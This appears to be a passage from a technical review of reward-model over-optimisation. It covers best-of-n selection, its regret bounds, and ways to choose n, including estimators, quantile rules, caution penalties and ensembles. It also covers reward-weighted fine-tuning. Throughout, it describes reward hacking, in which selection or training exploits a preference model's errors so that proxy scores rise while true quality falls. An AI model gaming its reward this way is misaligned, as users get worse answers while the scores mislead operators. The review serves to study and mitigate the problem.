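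These curves average the results for many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can look quite different. Gao and colleagues show the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?". With 10 draws, it selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it selected an answer about tornadoes that had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, and that answer still had the highest proxy score at 1,000 draws. With 30,000 draws, it selected an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55.

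The gold model thus preferred "pothole" to "sponge", the usual answer to the riddle. In an experiment like this, true quality means agreement with another imperfect model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. They also note that two preference models may share errors, so selection against real human judgements might behave differently.

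### The effects of model size and data

Larger proxy models were more robust. For best-of-n, both a and b changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a fitted every proxy size and only b changed. In both cases b became smaller as the proxy grew, so quality curved downwards less sharply. Because the changes are smooth, a developer can use a few small proxies to estimate how robust a larger one will be.

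More training data also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Proxies trained for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons had a test loss of 0.684, against 0.686 for a single pass, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. Guessing would give ln 2, or 0.693. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same test loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size and amount of training data, but found only weak evidence for this.

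"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared starting models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same proxy for both. Their quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This was unexpected because a more capable model might be better at finding the proxy's mistakes, which would make its quality peak earlier. The larger model started from a higher gold score and gained less from selection. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are small by today's standards.

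### How reinforcement learning compares

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its score also began to fall at a larger divergence. The divergence of best-of-n grows roughly with ln n, while PPO's, without a KL penalty, grew roughly with the square of the number of updates.

KL divergence counts changes that have nothing to do with quality, so we can't conclude from it that reinforcement learning is safer at a given divergence or that it wastes effort. If a policy chooses between two equally likely synonyms in ten places and learns always to use the same one, its divergence rises by 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 nats, which is more than the total divergence of best-of-1,000. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence works as a measure of optimisation within one method but not for comparing methods.

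The two methods looked much more alike when gold scores were plotted against proxy scores instead. For small improvements in this experiment, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked at a higher level.

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at each level of divergence, but its gold score at that level didn't measurably improve. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. This suggests that the penalty can limit how far training goes but doesn't steer the policy towards better answers. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. They could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update seemed to cause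 less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

They also used the formula to estimate the effect of retraining the preference model as the policy changes. If a and b stay constant and the distances add up across rounds, covering the distance d in k rounds with fresh labels raises the final gold score by b × d × ln k.

### A bound with two opposing terms

A fitted curve describes what happened in one set of experiments. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a guarantee for best-of-n that holds for any starting model and any preference model, given how accurate the preference model is. They measure its inaccuracy by ε², the average squared difference between the proxy score and the true reward on the starting model's outputs. They then compare best-of-n with some better policy, and call the shortfall in average true reward the regret. Once n is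 large enough, the regret is at most a constant times

R × C × ln(R/ε²) / n + √(n × ε²)

where R is the largest possible reward. The quantity C, called coverage, describes how far the better policy is from the starting model. It is the average, over the better policy's outputs, of how many times more likely they are than under the starting model.

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer as good as the better policy's. The second rises because selection can make an answer up to n times as likely. The average squared error on selected answers can therefore reach n times ε², and the average error can reach √n times ε. This worst case occurs when the preference model's errors are concentrated on rare answers that it overrates, which are the answers that get selected from a large batch.

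If R = 1, C = 10 and ε² = 0.0001, the bound is 10/n + 0.01 × √n, leaving out the constant and the logarithm. It equals 0.67 at n = 16, reaches its minimum of 0.19 at about n = 159, and rises to 0.33 at n = 1,000. At n = 10,000 it is 1.0, the largest regret possible, so it guarantees nothing.

A rising upper bound doesn't prove that quality falls, so Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the regret of best-of-n grows with √n. In other cases, no choice of n brings the regret below the order of ε^(2/3), while a more elaborate selection rule can reach the order of ε. For ε = 0.01, these are about 0.05 and 0.01. Best-of-n falls short because a larger n finds better answers but also gives the preference model's errors more influence, and the operator can't adjust one effect without the other.

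The disadvantage disappears when no answer is much more than C times as likely under the better policy as under the starting model. Tasks with right and wrong answers meet this condition. If the starting model is right 10% of the time, a policy that keeps only its correct answers makes each of them exactly 10 times as likely. In such cases, best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to the best possible guarantee.

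Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems where true quality is whether the final answer is correct. They drew about 20,000 responses per problem from each starting model and repeatedly sampled from these to simulate different values of n. With OASST, the smallest of their four preference models at 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy rose above the starting model's and then fell as n grew, while the proxy score kept rising. The table gives the change in accuracy at n = 8,192 as a percentage of the starting model's accuracy.

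| Starting model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +1.2 | +5.7 | +5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +11.5 | +27.4 | +30.5 |

Selecting with the OASST preference model gave worse results than no selection for all four starting models. The other three preference models still improved results at n = 8,192. The gain at that point could be smaller than at some lower n, but in several combinations of model and task, accuracy kept rising. Accuracy gains increase with the size of the preference model, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues found. But the preference models also differ in their training data and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate size.

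### Judging the same method by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Block co-wrote both papers, which measure different things and so don't contradict each other.

Sriraman and Block object to squared error as a measure of a preference model. Squared error depends on the scale of the scores, which best-of-n ignores. Preference models also learn from comparisons, so it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering of answers. They instead measure a preference model's error by e, the share of random pairs from the starting model on which it disagrees with the true ordering, with a tie on one side only counting as half. They judge the answers by their true win rate against the starting model. The shortfall in win rate against a better policy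 is then at most a constant times

n × e × ln(1/e) + E

The first term again grows with n, because selection favours answers on which the preference model and the true ordering disagree. The second term, E, shrinks as n grows. E is the total amount by which the better policy's probabilities exceed M times the starting model's, where M = n / ln(1/e). If the better policy makes no answer more than 20 times as likely as the starting model does, E is zero once M reaches 20.

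They also proved a lower bound for every method that samples from the starting model and scores the samples. It matches the upper bound up to a logarithmic factor, so by this measure no selection rule can do much better than best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of the answers | Average true reward | True win rate |
| Measure of the preference model's error | Average squared difference from the true reward | Share of random pairs in the wrong order |
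| Best-of-n at its best n | Can fall well short of the best method | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n at very large n | Can get worse | Can get worse |

The difference in the third row comes from rare answers with extreme rewards. The hard cases that Huang and colleagues constructed depend on such answers, which have little effect on a win rate. If selection returns a terrible answer 1% of the time, the win rate falls by at most one percentage point, however terrible the answer is, but the average reward can fall by much more. Win rate suits a chatbot whose developers want people to prefer most of its replies. The more pessimistic analysis is the relevant one for a system in which one very bad output matters more than many slightly better ones.

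An operator cannot use either bound to choose n. Suppose a preference model puts 5% of pairs in the wrong order. If the unknown constant is 1, the first term in Sriraman and Block's bound exceeds 1 at n = 7, which is more than any possible difference in win rate. The bounds have to cover the case where the model's errors fall on the answers that selection favours. In practice the errors may not fall there, so such a model could still be useful with far more than seven draws.

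### How general the pattern is

The measured curves have a single peak, and Khalaf and colleagues tried to prove that this shape is typical. Their theorem covers any method with one setting, such as n, that controls how strongly it selects. It requires that turning the setting up always raises the probability of a higher proxy score relative to any lower one. It also places a technical condition on how the probabilities change with the setting. Best-of-n meets both conditions when scores are continuous. A version of it that draws a random number of answers also meets them, as does the exponential policy that is the target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

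According to the theorem, the average true reward for all such methods has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Although Khalaf and colleagues call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", only the rise followed by a fall is over-optimisation. It happens when true reward increases with proxy score among the lowest-scoring answers but decreases among the highest-scoring ones.

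The theorem as stated is too broad because it covers any true reward that is bounded and never negative. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers in the bottom half by proxy score and for those between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles, and 0 for all others. The average reward under best-of-n is then 0.5^n + 0.9999^n − 0.99^n. It starts at 0.51, falls to 0.07 at n = 6, rises to 0.94 at n = 500, and falls to 0.37 at n = 10,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof mistakenly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with the strength of selection.

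The conclusion does hold for best-of-n in the narrower case where true quality rises with proxy rank up to some point and then falls. The average quality of the selected answer then can't have more than one peak as n grows. For example, let u be an answer's proxy rank, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let its quality be u − u^100. Quality follows rank closely for most answers, but it peaks at about the 95th percentile and drops to zero at the top. The average quality of the selected answer is 0.76 at n = 4, peaks at 0.82 at n = 10, and falls to 0.09 at n = 1,000.

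Khalaf and colleagues built a similar situation from 60,000 real responses to a single prompt. They made the proxy score agree with the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. True reward under best-of-n rose and then fell, as expected.

They also ran a more realistic test. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on labels from a larger preference model, then used them to choose among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, they deliberately made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human labellers. With some proxies, answer quality again rose and then fell as the number of draws increased. When a proxy's scores conflicted with the larger model's from the start, every additional draw made the answers worse, so it was best not to select.

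## Choosing how much to select and detecting over-optimisation

The right n for a new preference model depends on where that model makes its mistakes, so an operator has to measure it rather than calculate it from a formula. To do this, the operator runs best-of-n at several values of n on prompts that were not used to train the preference model, then judges the winning responses by some means other than that model's scores.

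### Measuring quality at several values of n

For maths or code, the judge can be a program that checks answers. For open-ended writing, it can be a group of people or a stronger model. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model as the judge, or a preference model that takes too much compute to run on every request. A judge trained on the same comparisons as the preference model is a poor choice because it may overrate the same answers.

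The operator can use one large pool of judged answers per prompt to estimate the results for every n, because the pool contains many smaller batches. Suppose a pool has six answers, and the judge's marks, in order from the lowest proxy score to the highest, are wrong, wrong, right, right, right and wrong. The higher-scoring answer is right in 9 of the 15 possible pairs, so the estimate for best-of-2 is 60%.

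| n | Possible batches | Batches with a correct winner | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The answer ranked k-th from the bottom in a pool of M answers scores highest in (k − 1 choose n − 1) of the (M choose n) batches of n. Averaging the judge's verdicts with these weights gives an unbiased estimate for any n up to M, but the estimate gets noisier as n approaches M. In a pool of 512, the top-scoring answer scores highest in half of all batches of 256, and the next one in a quarter. Each prompt's estimate then depends mostly on two or three answers, so the operator needs many prompts.

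The highest point on a measured curve is partly due to chance, so it's worth checking the chosen n on a second set of prompts. If two values of n give nearly the same quality, the smaller one takes less compute and relies less on the preference model.

### Why the proxy score can't show the peak

Adding an answer to a batch can't lower the batch's highest score, so the average winning score never falls as n grows, even if the preference model assigns scores at random. A rising score is therefore not evidence that the answers are getting better.

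In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this on the GSM8K maths problems. They stored 512 answers to each problem from three starting models, then selected among them using the small OASST preference model and the newer Skywork-Reward-V2, which has 1.7 billion parameters. With OASST, the selected answer's score kept rising as n grew, but accuracy eventually fell. The table gives the change in accuracy from n = 1 to n = 256, in percentage points.

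| Starting model | OASST | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

With OASST, the Gemma model gained at least 4.8 points at some smaller n, and the Qwen model did best with no selection. The best n depends on both the model being sampled and the preference model, so an operator who replaces either one has to measure it again.

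### Estimating from one judged answer per prompt

Judging a whole pool is expensive when the judges are people, and the users of a deployed system rate only the answers they see. Schweisthal and colleagues designed an estimator for this situation, BoN-DR, which needs one judged answer per prompt:

1. Draw more answers to the same prompt from the starting model, and score them without judging them.
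2. Find the judged answer's quantile u among them. This gives w, the multiplier of about n × u^(n−1) that best-of-n applies to the answer's probability.
3. Use a simple model to predict the judge's verdict on every answer, and average its predictions for the winners of all possible batches of n.
4. Correct that average using the prediction error on the judged answer.

The estimate for one prompt is

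predicted quality of the winner + w × (verdict − predicted verdict)

Suppose n is 16 and the judged answer is at the 90th percentile, so that w is 3.3. The model predicts that the winner is right with probability 0.80 and the judged answer with probability 0.70. The estimate is then 0.80 + 3.3 × 0.30 = 1.79 if the judge marks the answer right, and 0.80 − 3.3 × 0.70 = −1.51 if the judge marks it wrong. Neither number is a possible accuracy, but the average over many prompts is a sensible estimate. The corrections to 0.80 average zero if such answers are right 70% of the time, as predicted, and −0.33 if they are right only 60% of the time.

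The estimator is unbiased even when the predictions are poor, and good predictions make it more precise. It doesn't need token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models, and the same extra samples can be reused for every n.

To test BoN-DR, Schweisthal and colleagues revealed whether one answer to each of 3,973 GSM8K problems was correct. At n = 256, the estimator was nearly unbiased, but its nominal 95% confidence intervals were 13 to 36 percentage points wide and contained the true accuracy only 75–90% of the time. At that n, the multipliers give almost all the weight to a few judged answers, so the whole data set is equivalent to only about 25 equally weighted ones. With this much data, the estimator can detect a gain of 20 points but can't reliably detect a loss of 1.5.

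They also compared two rules for choosing n from the estimates. The first takes the n with the highest estimate. The second, Safe Improvement, computes a lower confidence bound on the gain over a single answer and takes the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is above zero. For Qwen with OASST, where selection only hurts, the first rule chose a harmful n in 73% of trials and Safe Improvement in 14%. The guarantee that Safe Improvement causes harm in at most 5% of cases holds only when the data set is large enough. Allowing n to go up to 512 raised its rate of harmful choices from 14% to 33%, so it helps to exclude very large values. Where selection works well, Safe Improvement gives up some of the benefit. For Gemma with Skywork, it gained 20.6 points, compared with 22.9 for the first rule.

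For all six pairs of models, using the uncorrected predictions to choose n gave a better n on average than taking the n with the highest BoN-DR estimate. The predictions were biased, but by nearly the same amount at every n, so the bias had little effect on which n looked best. Schweisthal and colleagues had fitted them on 3,500 other problems with known answers, and an operator may not have such problems. In a synthetic test with larger prediction errors, using the uncorrected predictions led to a median n of 256, and the chosen n was harmful in every trial.

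### Separating the number of draws from the strength of selection

In best-of-n, a single number sets both how many answers the operator draws and how strongly the proxy score counts. Sriraman and Block propose a top-quantile rule that separates the two:

1. Choose a selection strength M.
2. Draw N answers and score them.
3. Keep the N/M answers with the highest scores, rounding up.
4. Return one of those at random.

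With M = 10, the rule is ordinary best-of-10 when N is 10, returns a random one of the top 10 answers when N is 100, and returns a random one of the top 100 when N is 1,000. As N grows, the output approaches a sample from the starting model restricted to the top tenth of its answers by proxy score. However large N is, no answer becomes more than 10 times as likely as it was under the starting model. Drawing until an answer passes a fixed threshold has a similar effect, but this rule sets the threshold from each prompt's own batch, so scores don't need to be comparable across prompts.

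With the earlier imaginary preference model, which misjudges one answer in 1,000, best-of-1,000 did worse than a random draw, while best-of-n with the best choice of n reaches 2.0 standard deviations above average. The top-quantile rule with N = 1,000 reaches 1.7 standard deviations above average at M = 10 and about 2.2 at M = 50, where only about a twentieth of the answers it keeps are misjudged.

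M still needs tuning. At M = 1,000, the top thousandth consists entirely of misjudged answers, so the average falls towards −3 as N grows. Sriraman and Block's guarantee does not weaken with more draws, but actual quality can still fall to the guaranteed level.

The rule is also an inefficient way to raise the proxy win rate. With M = 10 and unlimited draws, the win rate is 95.0% at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, while best-of-20 reaches 95.2% at 2.05 nats with 20 draws. The benefit of the extra draws is a lower limit on how much more likely any single answer can become. Sriraman and Block argue for the rule mathematically, and they expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method where quality doesn't need to hold up as N grows.

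InferenceTimePessimism, the more elaborate rule that Huang and colleagues proposed, also separates the two settings. Its strength parameter is β, and smaller values select harder. It works as follows:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the weights max(0, (r − c)/β) average 1 over the batch, where r is an answer's score.
3. Go through the answers in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

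If four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 and β is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.75. The weights are 0, 0, 1.5 and 2.5, so the third answer has a 37.5% chance of being chosen and the fourth has a 62.5% chance. At β = 0.5, the cutoff drops to 0.15, and the chances for the four answers in order are 2.5%, 17.5%, 37.5% and 42.5%.

Weights grow linearly with the score in InferenceTimePessimism and exponentially in soft best-of-n. Suppose nearly every answer to a prompt scores 0 and a very rare one scores 1. With β = 0.1, InferenceTimePessimism makes the rare answer 11 times as likely, while the exponential policy makes it about 22,000 times as likely. If the high score is a mistake, linear weighting does far less damage.

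The ideal β depends on the preference model's average error and on how far the starting model is from the policy the operator wants to match. Operators know neither, so they have to tune β on judged answers. The scores also need a bounded scale on which the differences between them are meaningful. The number of draws required grows roughly as the largest possible score divided by β.

Huang and colleagues compared the rule with best-of-n fixed at 8,192 draws. For the rule, they used the best β they found. The table gives the change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy without selection. MATH is a set of competition problems, and MMLU here means the maths and chemistry questions of a multiple-choice exam.

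| Task and rule | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
| GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| MATH, InferenceTimePessimism | +3.4 | +18.4 | +41.5 | +26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-8,192 | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |
| MMLU, InferenceTimePessimism | −0.7 | +14.3 | +24.5 | +21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | +7.6 | +25.4 | +16.2 |

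Many of these differences are within the margin of error, and the comparison favours the new rule because only its setting was tuned. According to Sriraman and Block, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better in those experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of draws needed. Huang and colleagues note that their theory predicts best-of-n will do well on right-or-wrong tasks. Their rule might help more where quality comes in degrees, as in grading whole proofs.

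### Setting the strength from judged samples

Each of these rules has a setting that the operator must tune. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, tunes it in a one-time calibration. It takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to quantiles, and searches for the setting at which slightly stronger selection would leave true quality unchanged.

For best-of-n, that condition is that the average of quality × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) over all quantiles u is zero. The factor 1 + n ln u is positive for answers above the quantile e^(−1/n) and negative for those below. At n = 16, for example, increasing n slightly makes answers above the 94th percentile more common and those below it less common. The peak is where the quality gained from the answers that become more common equals the quality lost from those that become less common. If an answer's quality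 is u − u^100, as in an earlier example, the condition gives n = 10, which is the true peak.

For soft best-of-n with a fixed number of draws, the condition simply means that the operator can keep lowering the temperature as long as higher proxy scores correlate with higher true quality among the answers the rule returns.

HedgeTune assumes that quality has a single turning point, which isn't always true. The solution it finds could be a low point or one of several peaks. For ordinary best-of-n, plotting the pooled estimate at each n uses the same judged answers and avoids the assumption. HedgeTune is more useful for soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, where the setting varies continuously.

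Khalaf and colleagues devised best-of-Poisson to approximate the exponential policy with a single parameter, μ. It runs best-of-n with n set to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. At μ = 3 it generates four answers on average, but 5% of the time it generates only one and returns it without selection. At the same average proxy quantile, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than the exponential policy's. It is still vulnerable to a bad preference model, and in their experiments true quality rose and then collapsed, much as it did under best-of-n.

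In the same experiments, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature reached the peak true reward and held it as n grew. When the proxy was wrong about the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n beat ordinary best-of-n by 10% at equal n, from about 50 draws onwards. An operator who had already tuned n for ordinary best-of-n would gain less by switching.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Limiting how much more likely any answer can become also holds back good but unusual answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar to the preference model. They call this caution because it reverses curiosity, a technique that rewards a learning agent for reaching states it predicts badly.

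One method trains a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the preference model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the starting model. The predictor is less accurate on unusual text than on typical text, so its squared error on a candidate answer measures how unfamiliar that answer is. The selection rule subtracts a multiple of this error from the preference model's score and returns the candidate with the highest result.

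Training the predictor requires prompts and samples but no human labels. It also requires access to the preference model's internals, which a developer who rents one through an interface may not have. Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring each answer a second time.

Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with OASST and trained the predictor only on GSM8K prompts. They then tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder maths problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

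| Test set | Best-of-n, peak | Best-of-n, n = 512 | With caution, peak | With caution, n = 512 | Caution alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution at 512 draws beat plain best-of-n at its best n. On the other two sets, caution slowed the decline without stopping it, and at 512 draws it scored below the peak of plain best-of-n. Caution's peaks on those sets were only about one point higher than those of plain best-of-n. On unfamiliar tasks, the penalty would therefore help little if an operator can tune n, but would prevent much of the loss if they can't.

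The last column shows the results of ignoring the preference model's score and returning the most familiar-looking answer. On both unfamiliar sets, this did better than combining familiarity with the score, which suggests that OASST's scores were making selection worse there. With the penalty at four-fifths of the total weight, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 draws fell from 81.0% to 74.9% when Yu and colleagues had the predictor imitate a random network instead of the preference model.

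### Improving the preference model

A selection rule can only limit the effect of the preference model's errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to reduce the errors themselves by training several preference models and combining their scores cautiously. One method takes the lowest score from any of the models. Another takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement among them.

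Suppose an ensemble of three preference models gives answer A scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, and answer B scores of 3.5, 3.0 and 0.4. B has the higher average, 2.3 against 1.9, but its lowest score is 0.4, against 1.8 for A. Ranking answers by their lowest score would pick A, and so would subtracting a large enough penalty for disagreement from the average. In tests modelled on those of Gao and colleagues, with and without wrong labels, both methods practically eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n. Every model in the ensemble has to score every answer.

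Disagreement between ensemble members reveals only the errors they don't share. If half of the error variance is common to all members, averaging five of them lowers the total variance by 40%, and no number of members can lower it by more than 50%. *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (2023) found that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than those whose members were only fine-tuned separately, but some kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member made similar mistakes.

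Pessimistic reward training fine-tunes a single preference model to give lower scores to the outputs that a policy finds by searching for high scores, while still fitting the recorded human comparisons. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained against such a model performed well on a summarisation task without any KL penalty, even though it moved far from the original data. One task is weak evidence, and a model trained this way could also underrate good answers of a kind its data doesn't cover.

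The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons on the answers that selection picks. If the preference model misjudges one answer in 1,000, labelling 1,000 random answers would turn up one mistake on average. Labelling 1,000 winners from best-of-64 would turn up about 62, and from best-of-1,000 about 630. These mistakes affect what users see, and the preference model can be retrained on the new labels to correct them. Retraining changes which answers win, so the operator must measure the quality curve again, using judgements that were kept out of the retraining.

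### Warning signs

Between full measurements, an operator can watch the winners for signs that selection has gone too far:

- The judge and the preference model disagree among the top scorers. Overall agreement can stay high while this happens, so the operator should compare their rankings within, say, the top tenth of answers to each prompt.
- Winners are much longer than the other candidates for the same prompt, and the gap widens as n rises. Longer answers are sometimes better, so it helps to have the judge compare winners with losers of similar length.
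- The same openings, phrases or formatting turn up in winners far more often than in the rest of the pool.
- The starting model gives the winners unusually low probability. Any long text has a low total probability, so the fair comparison is the average log-probability per token. Without access to token probabilities, the predictor's error from caution can serve instead.

None of these signs proves over-optimisation, since an excellent answer can also be long and unusual, but the operator can use them to decide which winners to send to the judge first.

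### When there is no trusted judge

Every method for choosing n requires knowing the true quality of some answers. The alternatives to best-of-n replace n with M, β, a temperature or a penalty weight, and tuning any of these also requires such answers. The experiments avoided this difficulty by using problems with known solutions or by treating a larger preference model's scores as the true quality.

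Advice, long reports and research ideas may have to be judged by another language model or a person in a hurry, who may favour confident or well-formatted answers just as the preference model does. Quality would then appear to keep rising with n. Using several judges with different training would expose some of these errors, but the judges could still agree because they share an error.

Even with a good judge, the measured curve is an average over prompts, so an n that is right on average can be too large for some prompts and too small for others. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know where over-optimisation starts for a particular prompt, and Schweisthal and colleagues leave choosing a separate n for each prompt to future work. Without a judge, an operator can still keep n small. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was before selection, so a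 small n limits the damage from a bad preference model, but the operator still can't tell whether selection is helping.

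## Fine-tuning on selected or reward-weighted answers

A developer can fine-tune the starting model on sampled answers instead of selecting answers while the model is in use. In one round, the developer samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, gives each a weight, and trains the model on them with the ordinary next-token loss. Developers can repeat the round with the updated model, as Meta did for Llama 2, but even in a single round their choices affect what the model learns.

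### The weighted loss

For one answer, the ordinary loss is −ln π(y|x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. It is a sum over tokens, so an answer with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a loss of about 1.7. Fine-tuning on scored answers multiplies each answer's loss by a weight w:

loss = −(sum over sampled answers of w(y) × ln π(y|x))

In filtered fine-tuning, w is 1 for an answer whose score reaches a threshold and 0 for any other. In the most common form of reward-weighted fine-tuning, every answer counts, with the weight

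w(y) = e^(r(y)/β)

where β is a temperature. At β = 1, an extra point of score makes an answer count 2.7 times as much, and at β = 0.5 it makes it count 7.4 times as much. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, use this exponential form to describe reward-weighted regression, the family of methods that Peters and Schaal applied to robot arms.

For the weights to have their intended effect, the training code must add up the token losses within each answer. If it averages them instead, it divides each answer's weight by its length, and a 100-token answer counts five times as much as a 500-token answer with the same score.

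### The policy that each weighting aims at

In a very large sample, each answer turns up in proportion to its starting probability ρ(y|x). Its share of the total training weight is therefore

q(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × w(y) / Z

where Z is the sum of ρ × w over all answers. Apart from a constant, the loss for the prompt then equals Z × KL(q, π), so it is lowest when π equals q. Training aims at the starting model's probabilities, multiplied by the weights and rescaled to sum to 1.

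With a threshold, this target is the starting model restricted to the answers that pass. Their relative probabilities stay the same, and the KL divergence from the starting model is −ln of the share that passes. Keeping half of all answers gives 0.69 nats, and keeping a tenth gives 2.3 nats. If the developer instead keeps only the best of n answers to each prompt, the target is the best-of-n policy.

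In the earlier example with answers A to D, let the scores be 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let β be 1. The exponential weights are 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 0.50, 0.82, 1.11 and 1.00, which sum to 3.43. Dividing each product by that sum gives the last column.

| Answer | Score | Starting model | Filtered, score 2 or more | Best-of-4 | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
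| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| C | 2 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| D | 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

If D is a wrong answer that the preference model mistakenly scores at 10, its exponential weight becomes about 22,000 and it takes 99.8% of the probability. The best-of-4 column doesn't change, because best-of-4 uses only the order of the scores and D was already at the top. The filtered column doesn't change either. Both rules still return a wrong answer about a fifth or a quarter of the time, regardless of the size of the error.

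Peng and colleagues had a related problem, in which some weights became so large that training broke down, so they capped the weights. In the example, a cap of 20 would bring D back to 29%, about what it had before the mistake.

### Why KL-penalised reinforcement learning has the same target

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises the average score minus β times the divergence from the starting model:

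J(π) = (sum over y of π(y|x) × r(y)) − β × KL(π, ρ)

Both terms are averages over the policy's own answers, so they combine into one:

J(π) = β × (sum over y of π(y|x) × ln(ρ(y|x) × e^(r(y)/β) / π(y|x)))

The numerator inside the logarithm is Z × q(y|x), where q is the target with exponential weights. Taking Z out of the sum leaves

J(π) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π, q)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals q. The best policy for the penalised objective is therefore the exponentially weighted target, with the temperature equal to the penalty's coefficient. The table shows this for the four answers with β = 1.

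| Policy | Mean score | KL divergence (nats) | Mean score − KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Filtered, score 2 or more | 2.25 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| Exponential weights | 1.76 | 0.53 | 1.23 |
| Always D | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the target q as a Bayesian posterior. The starting model is the prior, and e^(r/β) is the evidence from the preference model. With a smaller β, the same scores count as stronger evidence.

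The two methods share a target distribution q, but they use the KL divergence between q and the policy π in opposite directions. The weighted loss depends on KL(q, π), which is large when the policy rarely gives an answer that the target gives often. Reinforcement learning depends on KL(π, q), which is large when the policy often gives an answer that the target gives rarely. Both methods lead to the same policy if the model can match the target exactly, but they may lead to different policies if it can't.

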